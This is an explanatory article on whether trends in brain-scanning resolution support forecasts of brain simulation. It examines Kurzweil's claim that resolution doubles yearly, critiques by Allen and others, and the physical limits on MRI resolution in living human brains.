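# Brain-scanning resolution and data growth: do the trends point to brain simulation?

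## What brain scans measure and what a brain simulation needs

Brain simulation means building computer models that behave as a brain does. In its most ambitious form, whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software and run it on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. In 2005 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that brain scanning was improving exponentially and would soon supply what such a model needs. Whether he was right depends on what scanners measure, which varies greatly between scanners, and on how much of a brain a model has to contain.

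### Neurons, synapses and the size of a human brain

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its branches, the dendrites, collect signals from other neurons, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries its own signal away. That signal is usually a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. An axon generally meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction where a spike releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience, and learning depends on these changes, which are called plasticity. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

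The human brain fills about 1,200 cubic centimetres and, by the usual count, contains 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) places about 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head with only a tenth of the brain's volume. About 16 billion more are in the cortex, the folded outer layer. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the brain also contains about 84 billion cells that are not neurons, most of them glia. How far a model could leave glia out is an open question.

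The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from cell counts in the brains of only four men, reported in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho, Grinberg and colleagues, 2009). *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates that this sample shows only that the male average lies somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, found an average of about 67 billion, and nobody has a convincing explanation for the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters for judging trends in scanning, because the whole span from 61 to 99 billion is a factor of 1.6, while the resolution of a hospital scan and that of a synapse map differ by a factor of many trillions in volume.

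The brain's wiring is hard to image because it is so thin. The finest axons and the necks of the small spines on which many synapses sit are about 50 nanometres across or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). To follow such a fibre through a tangle of others, an image needs several measurements across its width. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) therefore called for detail of about 5 nanometres in at least two directions in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from an Oxford workshop. Zanichelli and colleagues base their calculations on cubes of tissue 10 nanometres on a side, and they report that an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres has been enough to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex. Capturing synaptic detail therefore requires a resolution of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres.

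### Three places to scan from

A scan's spatial resolution is the size of the smallest detail it can distinguish, and its temporal resolution is the shortest time between two events that it can tell apart. A three-dimensional scan divides tissue into small boxes, called voxels, and gives each one a value. Small voxels do not guarantee fine spatial resolution, because software can divide a blurred image into any number of them.

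Some methods scan a living brain from outside the head, without surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, to which millions of neurons contribute. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer where neurons have been active. fMRI covers the whole brain, but even a sharp voxel of one cubic millimetre contains tens of thousands of neurons. A scanner may take an fMRI image every one to three seconds, but the blood signal needs about ten seconds to rise and fall, so more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image.

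Recording single neurons in a living brain requires surgery. In electrophysiology, researchers record neurons' electrical signals with electrodes, which can time individual spikes but only pick up nearby cells. In calcium imaging, they film neurons that glow when calcium enters them. This captures far more cells at once, but the glow is an indirect and slow measure of spikes. The neurons must also make a fluorescent protein, usually through genetic engineering, so single-neuron recordings from living people come from electrodes, mostly in patients.

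The highest-resolution images of the brain come from dead tissue. Microscopists fix a brain chemically, then usually cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Expansion microscopy instead swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve synapses. Both methods destroy the brain and capture its structure at a single moment. They have no temporal resolution because the tissue is no longer active.

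The table gives typical figures, most of them from Zanichelli and colleagues; those for electron microscopy are from Sandberg and Bostrom.

| Where | Method | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside a living head | EEG | 1 cm or coarser | 1–4 milliseconds |
| Outside a living head | fMRI | a few mm; 1 mm in sharper protocols | about 10 seconds |
| Inside living tissue | Electrode arrays | single neurons near the electrodes | about 1 millisecond |
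| Inside living tissue | Calcium imaging | 0.5–1 micrometre | about 30 images a second for one plane, 1–5 for a volume |
| Dead tissue | Electron microscopy | about 5 nm within a slice, 30–50 nm between slices | none |
| Dead tissue | Expansion microscopy | about 20 nm | none |

The table covers different technologies, so its rows don't show one technology getting sharper. An fMRI scanner and an electron microscope measure different things using different physics, and progress in one is not evidence of progress in the other. A model needs both kinds of information. The wiring determines which neurons can influence which, while recordings from living tissue help to determine how strongly they do so and later provide the test that the finished model must pass.

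### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", though people often use the words interchangeably, and Zanichelli and colleagues adopt their definitions. A simulation only has to reproduce a brain's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of detail.

The roadmap also gives a stricter definition of emulation. Suppose the brain's state at time t is x(t), and a rule f determines the next state from the current state and input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule, g, determines the output from the state, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own states X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It counts as an emulation only if F is the same as f,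 apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Taken literally, that standard cannot be met. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that a tiny initial difference grows until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave as the original might have on another occasion, which is arguably all one could ask.

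Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

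The distinction between simulation and emulation matters to the argument from scanning trends because only emulation requires data from inside the brain. Someone who wants only a simulation can fit a model to behaviour and may not need microscopy. The hope that better scanning will lead to emulation depends on a hypothesis in the 2008 roadmap that one can emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, given a full inventory of its parts and the local rules by which they interact. If so, emulation is largely a matter of collecting data, and the rate of data collection is the right thing to watch. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that modellers would need some understanding of function, if only to recognise which data are relevant.

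Zanichelli and colleagues add a minimum standard, which they call a minimal brain emulation. They grade models on the accuracy of their wiring, the share of neurons they include, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the realism of each neuron, timing, and neuromodulation (chemical signalling that changes how whole groups of neurons respond). A model that meets the standard is only a candidate, and how faithfully it matches a real brain is a separate measurement. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons.

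### How much detail is enough

Every emulation leaves out some details of the original system. Software that emulates an old computer, for example, reproduces its memory and processor instructions but ignores the currents in its transistors. This works because the currents affect the computation only through the bits they represent. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and their project assumes that the brain has it at some level between atoms and anatomy. A turbulent fluid has no scale separation, so nobody can predict its large swirls without calculating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain also lacked it.

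The roadmap's eleven levels of detail, which the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop, are meant to show where the gap might lie. The top three describe a brain by its mental functions, by the connections between its regions, or by the average activity of groups of neurons. Fiala thought these were too coarse to capture what makes one brain different from another. The other eight run from spiking networks down to quantum physics, and each includes everything in the level above it and adds more detail.

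| Level | What the model adds | Quantities to track in a human brain | Time steps per second | What a scan must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10¹⁵ | 10³ | images at 5 × 5 × 50 nm |
| 5. Electrophysiology | ion channels, currents and voltages along each neuron | 10¹⁶ | 10⁴ | images at 5 × 5 × 50 nm |
| 6. Metabolome | concentrations of small molecules, including neurotransmitters | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ | the same images and a chemical map |
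| 7. Proteome | concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10¹⁹ | 10⁴ | a map of proteins as well |
| 8. Protein complexes | the states those complexes are in | 10²⁰ | 10⁴ | protein states |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | their places within the cell | 10²¹ | 10⁶ | protein locations |
| 10. Single molecules | position of every molecule | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | type and position of every molecule |
| 11. Quantum | quantum interactions | about 10²⁶ atoms | 10¹³–10²⁰ | quantum states, which physics may put beyond any scanner |

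In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the small group of participants settled on levels 4 to 6, with a target scan resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres (5 nanometres across the face of each slice, and slices 50 nanometres thick). Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, while two others suspected that at least the earliest emulations would need elements of levels 8 and 9. Experiments have not yet settled the question. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the necessary level of detail as a strictly empirical question on which experts disagree.

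The last column is a problem for any forecast based on resolution. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that, down to level 5, microscopes had apparently reached the required resolution by 2008, and that the remaining task was to image a whole brain at that resolution. Below level 5, they expected sharper images to be of limited use because the missing information is chemical, and electron micrographs show little about which proteins or metabolites are present. Resolution is therefore not the main obstacle at any level for dead tissue, but it still is for scans of living brains, as the earlier table shows.

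### Doubling times and the cube rule

An exponentially growing quantity takes the same time to double whatever its size, and this doubling time is the usual way to compare rates of progress. If a quantity grows from an initial to a final value over a period t, its doubling time is

T = t / log₂(final / initial)

where the logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings. Sandberg and Bostrom found, for example, that the computer memory a dollar buys had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years. Ten is 2 multiplied by itself about 3.32 times, so T = 4.8 / 3.32, or a little over 1.4 years. For a quantity that shrinks, such as the size of a voxel, one turns the fraction upside down and gets a halving time.

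The formula gives a doubling time for any two points, even if the trend was never exponential. The result is also sensitive to the choice of points when there are few doublings between them. Suppose a measure of scanning rises fourfold in ten years, which gives a doubling time of five years. If the starting value was a record, and a typical machine at the time managed half as much, starting from the typical machine makes the rise eightfold and cuts the doubling time by a third, to 3.3 years.

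The resolution of a scan can refer to a length or a volume. A cubic voxel with edge length a has volume a³, so doubling the number of voxels in each cubic centimetre halves the volume of each voxel but divides its edge by only the cube root of 2, about 1.26. A voxel 1 millimetre across shrinks to 0.79 millimetres after one doubling, 0.63 after two, and 0.5 after three. Halving the edge therefore takes three doublings of resolution per unit volume and leaves eight times as many voxels to store.

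The same arithmetic works for voxels of different shapes. The roadmap's flat voxel of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres has a volume of 1,250 cubic nanometres, and the 10-nanometre cube in the 2025 calculations has a volume of 1,000, so the two requirements produce nearly the same amount of data.

A long extrapolation depends heavily on whether resolution is measured by length or by volume. Going from a 1-millimetre fMRI voxel to a 10-nanometre one reduces the edge by a factor of 100,000, which takes between 16 and 17 halvings, and the volume by a factor of 10¹⁵, which takes almost 50. If resolution doubled every year, this would take about 17 years measured by length and about 50 measured by volume.

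## Kurzweil's forecast that scanning resolution doubles every year

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) has a long chapter on reverse engineering the brain, which means working out how it operates by examining it. The chapter supports Kurzweil's forecast that machine intelligence would bring about a "Singularity", a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow, in about 2045. This would require software as well as powerful computers, and he considered the human brain the best available blueprint for that software.

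The argument of the chapter runs roughly as follows:

1. The resolution of non-invasive brain scanners doubles about every twelve months, per unit volume. Other kinds of scanning are improving at a similar pace, as is the speed at which computers turn raw scanner signals into images.
2. During the 2020s, robots the size of blood cells will be able to scan a living brain from inside its capillaries.
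3. To reproduce what a brain region does, researchers need only the basic pattern of its connections and an account of how each type of neuron in it behaves.
4. Once researchers have such data, working models follow soon afterwards.
5. Computers will by then be powerful enough to run the models.

Kurzweil concluded that the tools to model and simulate an entire brain would exist by the 2020s. He thought a simulation of human intelligence would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge tries to tell from conversation alone whether the other party is a person or a machine.

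Kurzweil granted that the scanners of 2005 were too crude for this. By his figures, fMRI had a resolution of one to three millimetres in space and a few seconds in time. He compared using it to studying an unknown computer by placing magnetic sensors around the case. The sensors might show that one circuit board becomes active whenever the machine updates a database, which would reveal roughly where and when something happens but very little about how. To learn how a circuit works, an engineer attaches probes to particular points and follows the signals, but neuroscience had no equivalent. The forecast therefore depends on how fast the tools would improve.

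### The evidence for the rate

The chapter gives the rate twice, in different words. The first version, given above, covers non-invasive devices, counts resolution per unit volume, and is definite enough to test. Later Kurzweil writes that scanning tools of every kind, including those that open the skull or destroy the brain, are doubling their "overall spatial and temporal resolution" each year. He doesn't define overall resolution, so it is unclear whether spatial and temporal resolution each double or only their product does.

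A chart accompanies the forecast, and a note at the back of the book lists three sources. One is a 1990 book by Manuel Trajtenberg on the economics of innovation in CT scanners, which use X-rays to make pictures of anatomy. Another is Michael Priebe, the head of the company Neuromed, though the note cites no publication by him. The third is a 2000 paper by Robitaille, Abduljalil and Kangarlu, who used an experimental 8-tesla MRI magnet to make images of the human head measuring about 2,000 by 2,000 points. Hospital magnets are usually 1.5 or 3 tesla.

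This is weak evidence for a forecast that runs for decades. CT and MRI work by different physics, so a trend line from one to the other partly reflects the introduction of a new kind of machine. If the early points are commercial CT scanners and the last is a one-off research magnet, the line is also steeper than the progress of typical scanners. Resolution per unit volume also depends on slice thickness, which the number of points across an image doesn't measure. Finally, CT and the 8-tesla images show the brain's anatomy but not what its neurons are doing.

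The improvement in image reconstruction is separate from any improvement in resolution. A computer has to turn a scanner's raw measurements into an image of the brain, and a faster computer does this sooner. It can also make some demanding scanning methods practical, but it cannot add detail that the scanner didn't measure.

Kurzweil had a more general reason to expect the trend to last. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he had argued that progress is exponential because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, and that when one method reaches its limit, another takes over. His best evidence came from computing. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. This growth had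 continued through five technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. In the essay, he gives no doubling time for brain scanning and says only that resolution increases with each new generation of scanners.

In a lecture the year after the book appeared, Kurzweil (2006) said he could give figures for the spatial and temporal resolution of brain scanning in 2014 that were likely to be correct. He compared individual projects to molecules in a gas, which are unpredictable even though the gas as a whole obeys precise laws.

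This is a serious answer to the objection that MRI must eventually hit a physical limit, because a different method could then continue the trend. But the comparison with computing is weaker than it looks. Vacuum tubes could take over from relays, and transistors from vacuum tubes, because all three do the same job. Brain scanners do different jobs, so an electron microscope cannot continue the trend for living brains once MRI reaches its limit.

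### Where yearly doubling leads

The claimed rate implies a definite path. By the cube rule, a voxel that measured 1 millimetre across in 2005 would after n years have an edge of

a = 1 mm × 2^(−n/3)

| Year | Doublings | Voxel edge | Comparable in size to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0 | 1 mm | a block of tens of thousands of neurons |
| 2014 | 9 | 125 micrometres | a block of dozens of neurons |
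| 2025 | 20 | 10 micrometres | the body of one small neuron |
| 2035 | 30 | 1 micrometre | a thick branch of a neuron |
| 2045 | 40 | 100 nanometres | a fine axon |
| 2055 | 50 | 10 nanometres | a fraction of the width of the finest axon |

For 2026 the formula gives just under 8 micrometres, while the sharper fMRI protocols of recent years still use voxels of about a millimetre.

The starting resolution changes the dates less than one might expect. At 3 millimetres, the coarse end of Kurzweil's range for fMRI, a voxel has 27 times the volume of a 1-millimetre voxel, so scanners would reach each later resolution almost five years later. If Kurzweil had meant that resolution doubles by length instead of volume, his forecast would have had scanners reaching 10 nanometres in about 2022.

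Kurzweil measured resolution by volume, and at the rate he claimed, non-invasive scanners would not capture synaptic detail until about 2055. That is ten years after his date for the Singularity and a quarter of a century after his deadline for the Turing test. The scanners would reach a coarser resolution of just under 200 nanometres in about 2042. Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon University was using that resolution to scan a mouse's nervous system, and Kurzweil described it as approaching what full reverse engineering needs. So even if resolution did double every year, non-invasive scanners could not produce a detailed scan of a living brain in the 2020s.

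### Scanning from inside

Kurzweil's solution was to scan the brain from inside. Billions of nanobots, robots no bigger than a blood cell (seven or eight micrometres across), would travel through the capillaries, record the neurons around them and transmit the data wirelessly. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell widths of a capillary, so a nanobot would never have to record anything more than about 50 micrometres away.

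Kurzweil discusses the blood-brain barrier at greater length than any other obstacle. This tightly packed lining of the brain's capillaries keeps most substances in the blood away from the neurons. A robot would have to be 20 nanometres across or less to slip through, and he thought that too small to be of much use. He suggested several ways around it. A larger robot could stay in the capillary and push a very thin arm through the wall, or it could break through and repair the damage. Drugs might open the barrier temporarily. Or the robot could stay in the blood and image the tissue outside with a miniature version of an optical camera then under development at the University of Pennsylvania.

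That last proposal shows how far the plan went beyond the evidence. Kurzweil relied on the camera imaging 150 micrometres into tissue, several times further than a nanobot would need. By his own account, the first versions could scan about a hundred cells, no more than 10 micrometres deep, in dyed tissue with the surface of the brain exposed. Only a future version was expected to reach 150 micrometres, and the camera would still have had to shrink to fit inside a capillary.

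Kurzweil inferred when nanobots would arrive from the falling cost of computation and the shrinking size of electronic and mechanical parts, not from any trend in brain scanning, since there were no nanobots to plot. He also pointed out that four major conferences were already discussing devices the size of blood cells. His date has since moved earlier and then later. In the 2001 essay he expected the technology by about 2030. In the 2005 book he called the 2020s a conservative estimate and expected nanobots to start extending human brains in the same decade. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, puts nanobots that connect brains to computers in the 2030s, though it keeps 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. By late 2026 nobody had scanned a brain with nanobots.

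### A pattern or every connection

The best part of Kurzweil's case is his argument that a scan might not have to capture much. He distinguished reproducing the general abilities of a human brain from what he called uploading, which means copying a particular person, including their memories and personality. The two projects need very different amounts of data.

| | Reproducing human abilities | Uploading a person |
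|---|---|---|
| What the scan must supply | the basic wiring pattern of each region | the important details of about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections |
| Computation | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 10¹⁹ calculations per second |
| Memory | 10¹³ bits | 10¹⁸ bits |
| Kurzweil's date | 2029 | end of the 2030s |

Kurzweil's case for the easier project relied on repetition in the brain's wiring. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which he estimated would compress to between 30 and 100 million, less than the program for Microsoft Word. Only part of that concerns the brain. A description so short can't list 100 trillion connections individually, so much of the wiring must come from rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly. His main example was the cerebellum, where he held that the genome describes the basic circuit once and the brain repeats it billions of times.

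He added that a whole is often simpler to describe than its parts. Modelling how the pancreas regulates insulin, for example, is much easier than modelling everything that happens in a single insulin-producing cell. If brain regions are like that, a modeller who knows what a region does can leave out most of its detail. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) takes the idea further and explains the neocortex, the large outer part of the human cortex, as some 300 million copies of one kind of pattern recogniser.

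On this view, the forecast hardly depends on the yearly doubling, because nobody would have to scan a whole living human brain at 10 nanometres. Researchers could study small samples from each of the brain's several hundred regions. Much of that work could use dead tissue, for which microscopes already had the resolution. Recordings from living animals might show how each type of neuron behaves.

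But the genome limits only the plan a brain grows from. Kurzweil estimated that an adult brain contains about a billion times as much information as the genome, and the difference comes from experience. He accepted that a model built from the general pattern would start out more like an infant than an adult and would have to learn the rest.

Differences between neurons of the same type may also matter. The biologist PZ Myers made this objection in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). Myers agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but argued that each pyramidal neuron, the most common large cell there, has its own shape and connections, which the genome does not specify, and that a brain built from identical copies wouldn't work. Kurzweil expected models to organise themselves and develop differences as they learned, so he was not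 proposing identical copies. It is still disputed whether a learning rule and a general pattern are enough to produce the right differences.

The models he cited could not settle that. The engineer Lloyd Watts had written software that located and identified sounds in real time, based on five parallel pathways in the human auditory system. Kurzweil also cited a simulation of the cerebellum with 10,000 granule cells, the most common type there, and about 1,400 cells of other kinds. The real cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons. Both models were respectable work, but they covered regions that neuroscientists already understood unusually well, and going from them to the cortex was a large step.

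Kurzweil set much stricter requirements for uploading. His memory estimate comes to 10,000 bits per connection, and he thought that only nanobots could collect so much detail from a living brain. He also doubted that copying without understanding would work in practice, because the copier would need a theory of how the brain operates to know which molecules matter and which are noise. In 2001 he had required only an understanding of local processes, not necessarily of higher-level ones. Sandberg and Bostrom based their roadmap on a hypothesis close to this earlier position.

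Kurzweil's test of success was whether a judge could tell the upload from the original person. Because this test measures only behaviour, passing it would confirm that the upload was a simulation. Whether it was also an emulation would depend on what the scan had captured.

### Paul Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft and founder of a large brain research institute in Seattle, disputed the idea that models follow closely behind data. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made their case in a *Technology Review* essay, "The Singularity Isn't Near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and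 Greaves thought the first unlikely by 2045, because neuroscience had only begun to explain the brain and would have to speed up enormously.

They did not expect it to speed up, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation between neurons, so that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". This objection is compatible with Kurzweil's claim that resolution doubles every year, because understanding might still advance slowly if every sharper image raised more questions than it answered.

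In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, since Allen's essay cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay. He said he had written the book to answer exactly such criticisms, including the claims that software lags behind hardware and that the brain is too complicated. In the book, he answers with the argument about repetition. If a brain region is simpler than the neurons in it, then complexity stops growing at some point as researchers move from cells to circuits, and they can ignore much of the variation that impressed Allen. He also accuses sceptics of linear thinking, because he thought colleagues who expected the work to take a century were assuming that neuroscience would continue at its current pace.

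Loeb, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, gave a different reason why exponential growth might not help in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), which compared brain science to astronomy. While transport advanced from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than anyone had thought, so travellers ended up further from its edge than before. Loeb argued that chip makers could soon put as many transistors on a piece of silicon as a brain has neurons, but neuroscientists had meanwhile learned that one neuron does far more than one transistor. The comparison is a good warning against counting parts, but it doesn't show how fast estimates of the brain's complexity are rising or whether they will keep rising. The brain, unlike the known universe, has a fixed size, and discoveries about it can make it simpler to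 simulate as well as harder.

In another reply to Allen, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argues that scanning allows people to simulate systems they do not understand, so the brake would not matter. This is the second of the three routes, duplication, and it gives up the advantage that made Kurzweil's forecast plausible, which is that someone who understands a region can make do with its pattern. Without that understanding, one has to copy everything that might matter, down to the synapses and perhaps below. At Kurzweil's rate, that means waiting until the 2050s for a scanner outside the head, or else relying on nanobots or dead tissue.

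The Allen Institute, which Allen founded, is now much more optimistic than the 2011 essay. Its *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human brain emulation might happen "in our lifetime". That is still well after the 2020s.

### From brain data to new algorithms

In *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, James Aimone (2017) of Sandia National Laboratories proposed a more modest version of Kurzweil's idea that brain data and computing drive each other. He started from the approaching end of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller and more numerous transistors on a chip. Over about ten years, manufacturers had reduced the smallest features on their chips from around 65 nanometres to less than 10, but ordinary processors had stayed at about 4 gigahertz because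 faster ones would overheat. Aimone expected only two or three more generations of shrinking and wondered what could replace that shrinking.

He proposed a feedback loop. Smaller electronics had given neuroscientists better sensors, which produced more and more data. The data should improve knowledge of the brain, which should suggest new algorithms and chip designs, and the better computers would then help to collect and analyse more data. He imagined a series of advances based on different parts of the brain, roughly from back to front. Deep learning, which uses many-layered artificial neural networks, had borrowed from the early visual system. Later algorithms might borrow from the way higher regions send expectations back to lower ones, then from memory in the hippocampus, and eventually from decision-making in the prefrontal cortex.

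Aimone's argument doesn't require anyone to simulate a whole brain, so it can withstand many of the objections to Kurzweil's. A single circuit might be enough to inspire a useful algorithm. But to call progress exponential, Aimone needs a quantity that grows exponentially, and he acknowledged that he had none. Computer engineers can count transistors or arithmetic operations. For brain-inspired algorithms, he considered measuring how little training data they need, but doubted that this would still be a sensible measure for future algorithms.

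He also acknowledged that much of deep learning rested on neuroscience from the 1940s and 1950s, decades before the rapid growth in data began, and that the hippocampus had had almost no influence on the design of computer memory, even though neuroscientists had studied it about as thoroughly as the visual cortex. Both examples suggest that more data about a brain region does not reliably lead to better algorithms. Progress since 2017 suggests the same, because the large language models that now dominate AI have improved mainly through more text, more computing power and better training methods, with little help from new brain recordings.

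## How fine MRI can see in a living human brain

Kurzweil's forecast that scanning resolution doubles every year is easiest to test on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the usual way to image a whole living brain in detail without surgery. Anatomical MRI scans show the brain's structure. Functional scans (fMRI) detect changes in blood oxygen, which alter the signal by only a few per cent, so they usually need larger voxels than anatomical scans.

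### How a scanner makes a voxel

MRI scanners detect radio signals from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. A powerful magnet makes slightly more of the nuclei point along its field than against it. A radio pulse then tips them sideways, and as they swing around the direction of the field, they give off a faint radio signal. The signal's frequency is proportional to the strength of the field, at about 43 megahertz per tesla.

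The scanner locates the source of the signal with gradient coils, which make the field slightly stronger on one side of the head than the other. Nuclei on the stronger side emit at a higher frequency. The scanner repeats the measurement with different gradients until a computer can work out how much signal came from each small box of tissue.

The value of a voxel is roughly the total signal from the water inside it, so a box with half the edge length holds an eighth of the water and gives an eighth of the signal. The noise doesn't shrink with the box. Most of it comes from the random thermal motion of charged particles throughout the head, and the receiver coils pick it up whatever the voxel size. Scanning for longer helps, but slowly. If a scanner repeats a measurement n times, the signal adds up to n times as much, while the random noise partly cancels and grows only by the square root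 of n. Putting this together, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) follows

SNR ∝ a³ × Bᵖ × √t

where a is the edge of the voxel, B is the field strength, t is the scan time and p is a number somewhere near 2. Halving the edge therefore costs a factor of 8 in signal-to-noise, and making up the loss by scanning longer takes 8², or 64, times as long.

In *T1-weighted in vivo human whole brain MRI dataset* (2017), Lüsebrink, Sciarra and colleagues wanted voxels 0.25 millimetres across instead of the standard 1 millimetre. Such voxels have a 64th of the volume, so images of the same quality would take 64², or 4,096, times as long, and a ten-minute scan would become about four weeks. The researchers accepted noisier images from a strong 7-tesla magnet, but still needed eight hours of scanning, spread over three months, with a volunteer known for keeping unusually still.

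By the same formula, each doubling of the number of voxels per cubic centimetre requires twice the signal-to-noise or four times the scan time. Scan times can't quadruple every year, so a yearly doubling would require the sensitivity of the equipment to double annually. Scan times become impractical long before voxels shrink from 1 millimetre to 10 nanometres. At 10 micrometres, the size of a small cell body, a voxel has a millionth of the volume it has at 1 millimetre, and a scan that took five minutes would take nearly ten million years with the same equipment.

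Stronger magnets help, but not nearly enough. Chu, Issac and colleagues (2026), in *Design of an 8‐Channel Transmit 32‐Channel Receive 11.7T Head Coil*, scanned the same fluid-filled model of a head at 7 tesla and at 11.7, the highest field yet used on people. Signal-to-noise rose 2.7-fold on average, and p was about 1.9 near the surface and 2.1 at the centre. Some of the gain near the surface came from a better receiver coil. The overall gain allows about 1.4 doublings of resolution by volume. If p were 2 throughout, going from 1.5 tesla to 11.7 would allow about six doublings. *MRI with ultrahigh field strength and high-performance gradients* reports that researchers consider fields of up to 20 tesla feasible for human scanners, which would add another one and a half.

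*Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013) identifies the movement of water molecules as a limit on MRI's spatial resolution. This limit would apply even to a noiseless scanner. In the roughly 20 milliseconds that typically pass between the radio pulse and the measurement, a water molecule in brain tissue drifts about 6 micrometres. The drift shrinks only with the square root of the delay, so keeping it to 10 nanometres would mean finishing the measurement in less than a ten-millionth of a second. Shortening the delay therefore offers no realistic prospect of tracing individual axons with MRI.

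### Movement, heat and nerves

A living person's head moves constantly during a scan. Lüsebrink and colleagues report that each heartbeat shifts it by about 0.15 millimetres and each breath by about 0.35, enough to matter when a voxel is 0.25 millimetres across. Even experienced volunteers drift by a few millimetres in an hour. The researchers fixed a marker to a moulded mouthpiece, tracked it with a camera 80 times a second and adjusted the scanner to follow the head. This corrects for movements of the skull but not for the pulsing of the brain inside it.

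Without such corrections, head movement can easily undo the benefit of a strong magnet. *In vivo imaging of the human brain with the Iseult 11.7-T MRI* (Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues, 2024) describes the first scans of living people at 11.7 tesla. Movement spoiled about two thirds of the high-resolution scans. On the same machine, Obriot, Amor and colleagues (2026), in *Human fMRI at 11.7T*, used brief extra measurements to track the head and correct the scan as it ran. The remaining movement averaged 0.05 millimetres, compared with 0.55 millimetres in runs without the correction.

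The radio pulses also warm the head. Their frequency rises with the strength of the magnetic field, and at 11.7 tesla their wavelength in the brain is 7 centimetres, about a third of the head's longest dimension. The waves therefore reinforce each other in some places, which may overheat, and cancel in others, which look dark in the image. Engineers reduce this unevenness by driving several transmitting coils separately, and safety rules cap the power that tissue may absorb. The cap affects some kinds of scan more than others. Chu and colleagues, whose limit was 20 watts per kilogram, calculated a local peak of 3.7 watts per kilogram for their sharpest scan and 11.7 watts per kilogram for a coarser scan that relied on stronger pulses.

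Finally, small voxels need strong gradients that switch quickly, but a rapidly changing magnetic field can make nerves fire. Feinberg, Beckett and colleagues (2023), in *Next-generation MRI scanner*, partly addressed this problem with the NexGen 7T, a rebuilt commercial scanner at Berkeley. Its gradient coil covers only the head and has three layers of winding instead of two, arranged to stimulate nerves less. The coil can change the gradient four and a half times as fast as a standard 7-tesla body coil, though nerve stimulation still limits how fast it can switch.

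### Why fMRI blurs

Fast switching matters particularly for fMRI, because the signal fades within tens of milliseconds and the scanner has to read out a lot of it after each pulse. Finer detail takes longer to read, so the last part of the signal is much weaker than the first, and this blurs the image. Feinberg and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, choosing smaller voxels made the blur larger. Their new coil moved that point to about 0.5 millimetres. Stronger magnets worsen the blurring because the signal fades faster. In grey matter it fades in about 28 milliseconds at 7 tesla and 19 milliseconds at 11.7 tesla.

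Blood causes a different sort of blur. Turner (2016) explains in *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* that blood carries the change in oxygen downstream from the active neurons, so the most common kind of fMRI gives its strongest signal at the surface of the cortex and in the veins there. Turner adds that a rise in the signal doesn't show whether the neurons in that spot are exciting or inhibiting others. A sharper image of the blood supply wouldn't resolve this ambiguity.

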